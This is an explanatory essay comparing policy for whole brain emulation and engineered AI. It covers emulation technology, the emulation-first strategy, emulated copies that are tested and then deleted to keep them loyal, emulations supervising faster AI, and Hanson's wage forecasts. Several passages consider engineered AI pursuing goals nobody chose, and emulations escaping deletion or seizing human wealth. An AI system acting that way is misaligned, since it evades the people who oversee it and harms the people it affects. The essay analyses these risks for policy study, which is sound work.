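# Policy priorities for whole brain emulation and for engineered AI, compared

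## Brain emulation, engineered AI and why they call for different policies

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. A laboratory would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. The running model, called an emulation, would behave as the original brain would. Engineered AI, which the literature often calls "de novo AI", is artificial intelligence that people build from scratch rather than by copying a brain. Today's language models are examples. Either technology could lead to machines with the full range of human abilities, so a government or funder that takes both prospects seriously has to decide what to do about each.

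The main policy priority for emulations is readiness, which means preparing laws, institutions, security and economic arrangements before the technology arrives. For engineered AI, it is design control, which means deciding which systems developers may build, how and when, so that nobody builds unsafe ones. This difference in emphasis rests on a claim about what kind of mind each technology would produce.

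### Copies, simulations and borrowed principles

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, takes the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means reproducing the workings of one machine inside another. The roadmap uses "simulation" for a model that matches only a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also matches the internal chain of causes producing those results, at some suitable level of detail.

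The formal version is short. Describe a system by a state x(t), which changes from moment to moment under a rule f given the inputs I, and which yields outputs O(t) through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the original if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This strict definition is hard to meet for brains because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a copy that starts out very slightly wrong will drift away from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Such a copy would do something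 the original might have done next, though not exactly what it did.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the distinction matters with a hypothetical language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or fail to find one.

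The closest thing to a working brain emulation is a fruit fly model that a group at UC Berkeley published in 2024, which Schons describes in *Building Brains on a Computer*. It uses the wiring diagram of all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain. The researchers sent simulated sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, and activity spread through the network as each neuron computed its firing rate from its inputs. The resulting patterns matched recordings from living flies reasonably well. However, the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to get this result, and the model did not fly, learn or court. A human emulation would extend the same approach to about 86 billion neurons, whose wiring would hold one person's memories and habits.

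A chatbot that drafts a letter is an example of engineered AI. The letter may read as though a person wrote it, but no part of the system corresponds to any part of a person's brain. Schons compares language models to airplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than feathers and muscle.

Neuromorphic AI lies between emulation and engineered AI. It borrows the brain's working principles without copying any particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom raise the possibility that researchers could learn to simulate the small circuits of the cortex, together with their learning rules, efficiently enough to use them as a general-purpose learning system. Such a machine would learn somewhat as a cortex does, but it would not have any person's memories or upbringing, and there would be no reason to expect it to have a person's conscience. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group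 3*, a study guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, very close copying of a brain gives an emulation, while copying only a few key insights could give an AI quite unlike a human being. There are intermediate cases, and a careless attempt at emulation could produce one, a copy that performs some human tasks but is alien in other respects.

### What it takes to emulate a brain

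The 2008 roadmap, which grew out of an expert workshop in Oxford the year before, divides brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation. These require, respectively, a detailed enough picture of the brain, good enough models of how neurons work, and enough computing power to run the result.

The scanning method the roadmap envisages destroys the brain. Technicians would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice. The thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across, and the workshop's consensus was that the images would need to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres throughout the brain. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells and their connections very well, but even sharp images show little of the chemistry that helps determine what a connection does.

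Translation turns the images into a model. Software has to trace each cell through the stack of images, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another), identify each cell's type and estimate the values that describe its behaviour, such as the strength of each synapse. Those values go into equations that describe how a neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience.

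Nobody knows how detailed the equations must be. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that emulation would require something between level 4, where the model tracks the firing of each neuron and the state of its synapses, and level 6, where it also tracks concentrations of chemicals inside small compartments of each cell. Emulation depends on brains having what the roadmap calls scale separation, which means that below some size the details stop mattering individually. Computers have this property, since one can reproduce a computer's logic without modelling the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids lack it, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulence in this respect.

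The same uncertainty makes it hard to say how much computing power would be needed. By the roadmap's estimates, running a human brain in real time takes about 10^18 calculations per second at level 4, about 10^22 at level 5 and about 10^25 at level 6. The requirement therefore varies by a factor of ten million across the range that the experts thought most likely. The emulation would also need a simulated or robotic body and some surroundings to act in, but these add comparatively little to the computing power required. How much warning society would get depends partly on which of the three inputs matures last.

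This list has changed in one important way since 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording activity in living brains as a core requirement, alongside mapping structure, because a wiring diagram alone does not determine many of the parameters in the equations. The roadmap left open how much of a neuron's function could be inferred from a scan. That question was still unanswered seventeen years later, and no method had recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once in any species.

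Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people building an emulation need only limited insight into how a brain produces thought. They need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes, much as a scribe can copy a manuscript in a language the scribe cannot read. This matters for policy because, if they are right, the first emulations could arrive while their makers still had no good theory of intelligence. People would know what to expect of an emulation from long experience of human beings rather than from understanding its machinery.

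As of December 2026, engineered AI is much more developed than whole brain emulation. Nobody has produced a faithful emulation of any whole animal. According to the 2026 forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced model of a complete organism reproduces the basic movements of a tiny roundworm but cannot learn. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away. Engineered AI is already in everyday use, and the strongest language models carry out long programming jobs with little human help.

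### Where the danger lies

The argument for treating emulations as a matter of readiness is that they would at first resemble the people they copy. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Anna Salamon calls emulations a "relatively known quantity" compared with other AI. An emulation of a cautious accountant, for example, should start out as a cautious accountant. The new dangers come from what its owners, or the emulation itself, can do with a mind that is also a computer file.

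Salamon points out that an operator could save an emulation at a moment of peak productivity and restart it from that version whenever its mood changed. A dictatorship could do the same to keep emulated officials loyal. Copies of one person might act together as a clan and gain power through commerce or hacking. Faster hardware would also give an emulation more subjective time, so one running at ten times human speed would experience ten years of thought in a calendar year. *Whole brain emulation*, a problem profile from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, adds that minds that neither age nor die could fix one set of values in place for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian government.

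These dangers come from copying, speed, ownership and use. Before a working emulation exists, a legislature can already ask who may copy a person, whether the copy can own property or refuse work, and who guards the computers on which it runs, because it knows a good deal about the beings the law would cover. Salamon similarly concludes that people could build more of the safety arrangements ahead of the technology.

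The argument is good, but it depends on the copy being faithful and staying that way. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* warns that the rules by which synapses change over hours and days are much less well understood than the firing of neurons. If the modellers got those rules slightly wrong, the emulation might start out recognisably like the original and then diverge, somewhat as long-term drug use changes a person's learning, emotions and personality. Deliberate editing raises the same worry, and Salamon grants that edited brains could become inhuman quickly. So a policy of readiness would need to include some design control, at least for poor or altered copies.

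Engineered AI has no human original to consult. Salamon observes that animals' values differ starkly between species, and that the range of values a machine might have seems much larger. 80,000 Hours notes that for many forms of advanced AI, it is unclear what goals, if any, the system would have. A developer may also produce a system with a different goal from the one they intended. If the fault lies in how the system is built, a customer can follow every instruction in the manual and still be running a system that pursues a goal nobody chose. Such a design is called intrinsically unsafe because careful use cannot make it safe.

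Rules for users come too late for a system of that kind. Policy has to apply to the developers, by limiting what they may build and setting tests a system must pass before they go further. The most restrictive option is a moratorium, an agreed and enforced halt to the development of more capable AI.

Engineered AI could also be copied and run at high speed, and Salamon gives both as reasons to expect rapid change from artificial general intelligence of any sort. It raises most of the same questions about use and ownership as emulations do, as well as the question of what goals the system pursues. Neuromorphic AI belongs with engineered AI here, despite its biological origins, because it too lacks a human original whose character could serve as a guide to its goals. The two policies are hard to keep separate, because better scans, better neuron models and faster computers help people build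 brain-like AI as well as emulations. In this debate, "spillover" means the use of emulation research to build brain-like AI before any emulation works.

### The order of arrival and the three positions

Both technologies may come eventually, so some of the argument is about which should come first. Differential technological development is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that they arrive in a safer order. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the 2014 book, presents it as a general principle, with special weight on technologies that raise or lower the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The principle does not settle which technologies are protective, and people disagree about whether emulation is one of them.

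Emulations would probably be followed by a more capable kind of AI. Salamon argues that if human researchers can design such an AI, emulated researchers can do so faster. If the first human-level machine minds are emulations, the world therefore has to survive two transitions, the first when emulations arrive and the second when the more capable AI does. For this reason, 80,000 Hours, drawing on Bostrom, warns that developing emulations first could raise the total risk.

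These facts have led to three policy positions. The emulation-first strategy is to try to make emulations arrive before human-level engineered AI. Salamon tentatively leans this way, thinking that emulation probably improves the odds, but considers whether anyone can make it come first the most uncertain part of the case. A more modest position is to prepare for emulations whenever they come, without hurrying them. 80,000 Hours is fairly confident that research on governing emulation could be important, but unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good overall. The third position is to give priority to controlling engineered AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives one reason for this, arguing that human emulation is unlikely to be available while general AI is arriving and the danger is greatest.

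One person can hold more than one of these views. Someone might spend this decade on design control because engineered AI is close, and still want a few lawyers and economists to work on emulation. A supporter of the emulation-first strategy more or less has to support readiness too, because the strategy aims to bring emulations sooner, and will also need design control in time for the second transition. It is hard to be enthusiastic about emulation research while strongly fearing spillover, because the same grant for brain imaging may advance both emulation and the brain-like AI that was supposed to come after it.

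## The case for developing emulations before engineered AI

Supporters of the emulation-first strategy can accept that emulations would be dangerous, because they claim only that a world with emulations would handle engineered AI better than the present world would. Salamon, in a talk presenting joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, starts from the premise that business as usual cannot last. It could give way to any of four lasting conditions: totalitarianism, human extinction, an explosion of machine intelligence that people control, or one that they do not. A world of emulations would not last either, because of the second transition, so the question is whether passing through such a world first would improve the odds of a good outcome.

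Many people who worried about advanced AI shared Salamon's view that emulation would offer a safer way into general AI. Salamon's 2011 conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority held this view.

The poll deserves little weight. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the wording of the question, and people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample. Those who disagreed were working on general AI, which could mean that they had a stake in the answer or knew more about the subject. Someone can also think that developing emulations first would be safer without thinking that anyone should fund the effort, and a similar workshop in 2011 concluded, on balance, against speeding up emulation technology.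 The case has to rest on the mechanisms by which emulations are supposed to help.

### Choosing and testing known minds

Salamon proposes using the great deal people already know about human psychology to select candidates for emulation and design institutions for them in advance. A project that wanted an emulated researcher to guard a dangerous experiment could interview candidates, read their records and ask former colleagues how they behave under pressure. It could also write rules that reward the researcher for reporting a breach and penalise hiding one. Economists call this mechanism design, and they call rules incentive-compatible when honest behaviour serves each person's own interests. Nobody can do the same for an engineered AI that exists only as a research plan, because nobody knows yet what would count as a reward for it.

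A race between developers makes this difference more important. Salamon worries that an arms race would reward whoever sacrifices safety for speed. An engineered AI may still work if its developer skimps on safety to save time. An emulation project has less room to do this, because a copy that can do the original's job at all probably has most of the original's motives too. A rushed project is therefore more likely to produce a useless emulation than a capable and hostile one. Some trade-off between speed and safety remains, since a slightly damaged copy might still be useful enough to run.

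Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how a project with a working emulation could save its state and make copies, which would at first share the motives and loyalties of the saved version. The project could put some of these copies through long psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software while they responded. If a thousand copies of an official each received a convincing offer of a bribe and refused it, the project would have better evidence about that official than any employer has ever had about an employee. To keep the trusted copies loyal, the project would regularly delete them and restart from the saved state, and the copies would have to accept being deleted. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that would sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

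The same technique might let rival governments enforce a ban on dangerous AI. A ban needs inspectors, but neither side wants the other's inspectors to see its defences. Shulman suggests joint teams of trusted copies from each side, working inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Each inspector would be able to raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, so that nobody could hide a code in them, and regularly returning the inspectors to their saved states would erase any secrets they had learned. A country could then admit them without revealing much about its defences.

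The scheme is ingenious, but Shulman accepts that a government with one loyal copy for each of its other residents could use them either to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. The mechanism would make coordination easier, but the result would depend on who was coordinating and for what purpose. The scheme also assumes that copies would stay as loyal as the tests suggested and that treating them this way would be acceptable. Both assumptions are open to doubt.

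### Watching the AI that comes next

Emulations could also supervise the engineered AI that followed them. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would do about eleven months of human-speed thinking while a human supervisor slept for eight hours. An emulation running at a similar speed could keep up, and Salamon points out that many copies could share the work.

Later defenders extended this argument to emulations that try to make themselves cleverer. Suppose an emulation makes many altered copies of itself, keeps the ones that perform best, and repeats the process. Most alterations to a brain do harm, and the obvious way to test whether an altered mind is cleverer is to give it hard problems and wait. The process would therefore be slow in the emulations' subjective time, even if it looked fast from outside, and other emulations would have time to notice and step in. They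 could do so only if they had hardware as fast as the experimenters' and the authority to stop them. The argument therefore supports strict regulation of emulation, or even a single owner, as well as emulation itself.

Emulations could also reduce the risks of engineered AI in more ordinary ways. If emulated people were plentiful and cheap, the developer of an engineered AI could ask for human judgement at many more points in its training. Emulations would also do much of the work that would otherwise make engineered AI profitable, so investors would have less reason to rush its development. And people who lived on servers would want those servers well policed, because a thief could steal a copy of someone and force it to work. The same policing would make it harder for a rogue AI to find somewhere to run.

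These are reasonable points, but most assume that emulations would be cheap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an hour of an emulation's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. At those prices nobody would use emulations for routine checks, and they would take very little business from engineered AI. If the price fell far enough for emulations to be plentiful, the economy would probably grow much faster, and some of the new wealth would go into AI development. So cheap emulations might speed up engineered AI even while making it somewhat less profitable.

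### What a four-year lead is worth

The most striking part of the case concerns time. If a project is L calendar years ahead of its nearest rival, and its emulations run at s times human speed, the lead is worth L × s subjective years. Salamon takes L from the nuclear bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. If there were enough hardware to run emulations at a thousand times human speed, the same lead would give

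4 × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

in which to design careful safety measures. A leader who would otherwise have to choose between safety and winning could have both.

The idea still attracted people more than a decade later. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the researcher known as davidad discuss a plan for uploading human minds. The introduction presents uploading as a way to run safety researchers faster, a third option for people who had thought they must either slow AI down or make those researchers more productive.

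However, the result is only as good as the speed that goes into it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the likely limit at about five times human speed, given present connections between chips. Salamon's four-year lead would then give

4 × 5 = 20 subjective years.

At five times human speed, a team of emulations with a four-year lead would have 20 subjective years to work, 16 more than a team of ordinary people would have. Getting 4,000 years at that speed would require a lead of 800 calendar years. A six-month lead would give the team two and a half years, compared with 500 at Salamon's speed of 1,000 times human.

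Sixteen extra years would still be valuable, because a project could train a new generation of specialists and let them find the mistakes of the old one. But this would be a much more ordinary advantage than having 4,000 years, in which researchers could be wrong about their whole approach, discover the error after a century or two, and start again. With only 20 years, they would need a roughly correct approach from the beginning.

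Extra copies could make up some of the difference. Two hundred emulations working for 20 subjective years would put in 4,000 researcher-years. By the same memo's central estimate, each emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, so two hundred would need four million, or about a tenth of the memo's projection for the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026. A government could get 4,000 researcher-years far more cheaply by hiring people. But people could not produce, during a short lead, the long sequence of results, each depending on the one before, that a really fast mind could. Emulations running at only five times human speed would lose most of that advantage.

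Another complication is that only thinking would speed up. Chemical reactions would take as long as they do now, and so would training runs on a given set of machines. Salamon's 4,000 years of thought would therefore come with only four years in which to run experiments.

Salamon sees a benefit in this imbalance. Designers can make AI by brute force, for example by searching through enormous numbers of designs until one performs well, or they can use theory to work out in advance how a system should behave and why. Brute force is attractive when computing is plentiful and good researchers are scarce. Fast emulations would provide a lot of researcher time per unit of computing, which would favour theory. A designer who understands a system is more likely to know what it will do.

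In the talk, Salamon quotes a joke by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The joke parodies Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Salamon argues that the drop would stop from an emulation's point of view. If computers become twice as fast, an emulation running on them also thinks twice as fast, so the number of calculations a computer performs in each of the emulation's subjective hours stays the same. An emulated researcher monitoring an experimental AI would not see it get faster every year.

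This argument leaves out the computing power that the emulations would use. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading language model, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. At that rate, emulations would use a great deal of computing power for the thinking they provide. A project short of chips would have good reason to use engineered AI instead, which the strategy was meant to delay.

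### Would faster minds help safety more than its rivals?

In Salamon's calculation, careful developers get the extra time, but careless developers would also have access to emulations, if not immediately then soon. Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, two writers on AI and decision theory, debated this point in an online exchange about whether safety researchers should do their work now or wait for emulations.

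Dai favoured waiting because he thought unaided humans had only a tiny chance of working out how to build a safe AI before somebody built an unsafe one. Theoretical work done now might also help the builders of unsafe AI, and Dai thought it would do more harm than good if it made them even slightly more likely to finish before emulations arrived.

Nesov agreed that the chance was tiny but did not see why emulation would improve it. Emulation would bring both safe AI and catastrophe closer in calendar time. A little algebra makes the point clearer. Suppose that safe AI takes S researcher-years of work and unsafe AI takes U, and that the two sides have m and n researchers. The safe side finishes first if

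S/m < U/n.

If everyone's researchers run k times faster, both sides of the inequality are divided by k, so the winner stays the same but wins sooner.

The result changes if only the careful side has emulations, because then only the left-hand side is divided by k. Suppose safe AI takes ten times as much work as unsafe AI. Without emulations, the careful side needs more than ten times as many researchers as its rivals to win. If it alone has emulations, and they run at a thousand times human speed, it needs slightly more than a hundredth as many. At five times human speed, it still needs more than twice as many.

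Nesov accepted that a group that dominated emulation could have thousands of subjective years for safety research, while ordinary researchers probably had 50 to 80 years at most. But Nesov thought such dominance was very unlikely, perhaps no more likely than solving the safety problem without emulations.

Dai had two replies. First, safe AI is so much harder to build than unsafe AI that the careful side needs an enormous advantage to win the present race. A race to control emulation would be fairer, since everyone would be trying to build the same thing, and a small lead might be enough. Second, the winner would not have to start out as a safety group, because anyone who dominated emulation would already have most of what advanced AI could offer and could take a long time to think before building it. Nesov answered that people might rush ahead out of plain stupidity, and concluded that safety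 theory was worth developing beforehand so that a decision to delay would look respectable. In a related discussion, Nesov guessed that the chance of never solving the problem was about 95 percent if people worked on it before emulations arrived, and 97 percent if they did not.

Nesov seems to be right on the main point. Speed alone does not make fast minds favour safety, and a supporter of the emulation-first strategy has to explain who would control them and for how long. Dai's replies do show that one leader might be enough, and that the leader need not start with a special interest in safety. Salamon's point about theory also supports Dai's case a little, because the algebra assumes that both sides are limited by the number of hours their researchers can think. If unsafe AI depends mainly on computing power, faster thinking will help its builders less than it helps theorists. But this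 advantage disappears if the builders can reach unsafe AI by brute force before emulations exist.

### What the strategy would fund

The strategy requires speeding up scanning, neuron modelling or computing hardware. Salamon regards hardware as hard to influence, and a research grant is very small compared with the chip industry's spending. Scanning is more promising because engineers can automate it. Salamon considers computational neuroscience, which supplies the neuron models, the most likely bottleneck and suggests that funders could put more money there.

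The roundworm *C. elegans* supports that guess. Researchers have had the complete wiring diagram of its roughly 300 neurons for nearly four decades, so neither a missing diagram nor a shortage of computing power can explain the lack of a faithful emulation. For human brains, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* leaves open whether scanning or learning the rules by which neurons change will delay emulation longer. A million laboratory measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. The field might have to pay most of this cost only once, because people seem to differ more in their wiring than in the rules. Each new person would still need a new scan.

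Some supporters of emulation expect spillover to come mainly from neuron models, and would therefore put the money into scanning. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, makes a related case for connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect. Byrnes calls getting emulations first "desirable but unrealistic", because anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AI. But if complete maps of human brains already existed by then, emulation might soon follow, and with secrecy and luck there might even be a few years with emulations but no brain-like AI. Byrnes also expects that more maps of the cortex would help AI developers only a little in understanding how a brain learns, because the maps would mainly record what it has learned.

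This plan is more careful than funding everything at once, but it gives up a good deal. The maps might go unused for years while AI developers moved ahead. Byrnes admits that people building brain-like AI can fill a gap in the science with an artificial part, which isn't an option for someone copying a particular person.

Scanning a human brain would also be a very large industrial project. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad roughly estimates the cost of one method, which expands the tissue elevenfold in each direction so that ordinary light microscopes can see the fine detail. A human brain and spinal cord would expand from about 1,400 cubic centimetres to about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope would need 190 trillion seconds to image this, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

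Powerful X-rays might reduce the cost of imaging equipment to about $3 billion, if engineers could make X-ray imaging ten times faster. But X-rays show shape much better than chemistry, so X-rays alone would be enough only if the shape of a neuron and its synapses revealed which receptor proteins they contained and in what quantities. To find out whether it does, researchers would first have to label those proteins in sample tissue by the slower method.

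With an initial $1 billion, davidad would set up separate teams to work on the uncertain steps. Two would try different ways of labelling proteins. Others would build an X-ray facility for brain imaging, grow small pieces of human neural tissue for testing, and design assembly lines for microscopes. A machine-learning team would try to predict living activity from a scan of dead tissue, and another group would finish emulating the roundworm. This order of spending seems sensible, since a failure in the test tissue would show up before anyone had bought the 600,000 microscopes. 80,000 Hours mentions that work on simple animals would also give society some warning before human emulations arrived.

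Some supporters of this research are not trying to put emulations first. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne call for technology that can map entire mammalian brains, because existing maps of small pieces of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They hope these circuits will give clues about how to train engineered AI to behave well. A funder could accept that argument even if certain that engineered AI will come first.

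Salamon also raises the possibility that a limited, partly controlled AI could do the research needed for emulation, and that the emulations could then work on more advanced AI. Under this plan, emulation would not have to come before every kind of engineered AI. But people would have to trust a fairly powerful engineered system before any emulated researcher could check it, so design control would have to come first.

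## Preparing law, markets and institutions for emulations

Most of the preparation for emulations follows from two forecasts. One is that cheap copying would push wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy. The other is that groups of loyal copies would gain power faster than any one country's laws could restrain them.

### How copying would lower wages

The economic forecast comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who hears that somebody will pay to make a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, while the copy would start with nothing. If she is indifferent to having a double, she only has to consider whether the copy would find its life worth living, and she agrees if it could earn enough for some minimum standard of living. The copy would not need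 savings, because it could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

Many emulations would refuse such an offer, but copies of the few who accepted could fill the whole market. They would keep copying themselves until the wage fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. The process would be slower in professions where no emulation had trained, but a lender could pay to train one copy, and every copy made from it would start out qualified.

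Some purely illustrative numbers show how this works. Suppose it costs $10,000 a year to run one emulation, and the most willing lawyer wants another $10,000 for loan repayments, security and a pleasant virtual home. Suppose also that clients spend $100 million a year on contract law, however cheap lawyers become. Before emulation, this money employs 1,000 human lawyers at $100,000 each. A copy could earn $80,000 more than it needs, so copying continues until the wage reaches $20,000, at which point the market employs

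$100,000,000 / $20,000 = 5,000 lawyers.

Human lawyers who cannot live on $20,000 have left the profession. If low prices attracted new clients, there would be more than 5,000 lawyers, but they would still earn $20,000 because anyone could make another copy at that wage.

Hanson expects the minimum itself to fall, because lenders would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, and copies of those people would multiply fastest. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book-length treatment of the same scenario, estimates that almost all wages would be within about four times the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities once copies of 1,000 different people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds. Economists call wages near subsistence "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth tends to keep most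 people poor. Hanson estimates that total output would meanwhile double every few weeks, because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines.

All this depends on cheap hardware. At $8,000 an hour, the low end of the 2026 forum memo's estimate, running an emulated lawyer for 2,000 hours a year would cost $16 million, and no lender would finance one. A finance ministry could therefore use the cost of running an emulation as a rough sign of how urgent these preparations are.

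The forecast also depends on engineered AI being slow to develop. *The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2016. If engineered AI could do legal work more cheaply, nobody would make 5,000 emulated lawyers, but human wages would probably still fall. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson applied the same argument to any machine that factories can make and that can do most human work. Economic preparation is therefore useful whichever technology comes first.

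### Ownership, insurance and taxes

Hanson mainly proposes that people own something besides their ability to work, rather than trying to stop wages from falling. If emulations spend much of their income repaying loans, ordinary people who hold shares in the lenders can grow richer while their wages disappear. In 1994 he suggested letting workers exchange a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. In the 2012 talk he compared the humans of this future to retirees, who no longer produce anything. Nobody kills retirees for their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the institutions everyone else relies on.

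A person with $50,000 in a fund that kept pace with the economy would have $3.2 million after the economy had doubled six times, while a person with no savings would still have none. Since most people own little besides their ability to earn, the remedy works only if they acquire some capital before wages fall.

Hanson describes one way to insure workers against mass job loss on the blog Overcoming Bias. The parties first define the event to insure against, such as a fall in labour force participation from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in under ten years, before some fixed date. A seller then takes assets that should keep their value either way, such as global index funds, and splits each into two claims, one that becomes the asset if the event happens and one that becomes the asset if it does not. Workers buy the claims that pay out if the jobs disappear. Investors who doubt that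 this will happen buy the others, and if they are right, they do better than if they had bought the asset itself. The seller takes no risk, since exactly one of the two claims will pay. The price of the workers' claim would also give the public a rough running estimate of how likely investors thought the event was.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 percent annual risk would cost about $300 a year. This is cheap, but the insurance would replace only about one year's wages. Replacing twenty years' wages would cost closer to $6,000 a year, unless the assets rose sharply in value once machines took over the work, as Hanson's growth forecast implies. One critic objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society, and Hanson answered that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. Existing regulations may forbid selling such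 split assets to workers, so legislatures may have to change the rules first.

If voters want more than this, Hanson would rather tax emulations and copying than ban them, and give the money to those who lose out. A ban in one country would only move the first emulations to another. Computers would also keep improving during the delay, which would make the change more sudden and give the first emulations a bigger advantage over latecomers. He admits that the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if each copy counts as a person. He also warns against taxing emulations very heavily, treating them as property, and segregating them, because sharply segregated groups are more likely to rebel.

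### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's *The Age of Em* for Econlib in 2016, accepted for the sake of argument that emulation would work, but called the idea that the world economy could double every month or faster Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning laws, other regulations, shortages of key resources and tasks that only biological humans could do would all slow growth, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the annual growth rate. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that one could have made the same argument before farming or before industry, each of which raised growth enormously. He added that a city or nation that could dominate the world by removing the obstacles would have a strong reason to do so.

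Hanson's reply makes a large jump in growth more believable, but it is weak evidence for a doubling time of one month. If growth rose only from 3 to 6 percent a year, the $50,000 fund would be worth about $90,000 after ten years, which is not enough to live on for long. The bottlenecks Caplan describes would probably slow the copying of emulations too, so wages might take longer to fall. Even so, a government that relied on private investment alone would be depending heavily on Hanson's growth estimate being right.

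Caplan also doubts that humans would keep their wealth. Fast emulations would live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, or about a hundred generations. If each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the risk over the year would be

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39 percent.

Caplan's 0.5 percent is only illustrative, and the risk could differ between generations, but Hanson did not dispute the reasoning. He replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and could say little about what would happen after the age of emulations, which he expects to last a year or two. A guest post for Scientific American, *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, goes further than Caplan and predicts that clever emulations will find a way to take all of the humans' income. Shares and insurance contracts protect people only while somebody enforces them.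 Hanson therefore wants humans and emulations to use the same courts, banks and markets, so that emulations could not easily rob humans without endangering their own property.

The economists Caplan and Hanson disagree most sharply about slavery. Caplan thinks that owners would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint, and would threaten them with pain because they could not resign. In a later Econlib post, he predicted that people would treat emulations much as they treat video game characters. Hanson replied that threats of pain motivate people only in the most routine physical work, and that emulations are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan countered that Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution and still built the bomb. Hanson added in *Caplan Debate Status*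 that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

*The Age of Em* also argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. The lawyer example suggests this is only partly right. An owner who gave a copy nothing but computing power would save $10,000 a year, half the wage. Competing owners could then sell legal work for little more than $10,000 and drive out every free copy that needed $20,000. Low wages make slavery unprofitable only if free emulations need hardly anything beyond their hardware. If they need more, they will also need a law against owning emulations, which will be easier to pass before businesses depend on slavery.

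### Groups of copies and the limits of national law

Shulman's 2010 paper gives a reason to doubt that one country's law would be enough. The argument starts with the productivity of superorganisms, which are groups of copies willing to be deleted for shared aims. Shulman thinks that deleting a copy after each short task and restarting it from its best moment might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. A group could also teach thousands of copies the same subject by different methods, keep the one that learned best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would want to escape both arrangements.

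Some people might well agree to them. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might think being deleted is no worse than losing a day's memories, if a copy saved the night before carries on. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. As with low wages, a few willing people would be enough, because all the copies could be made from them.

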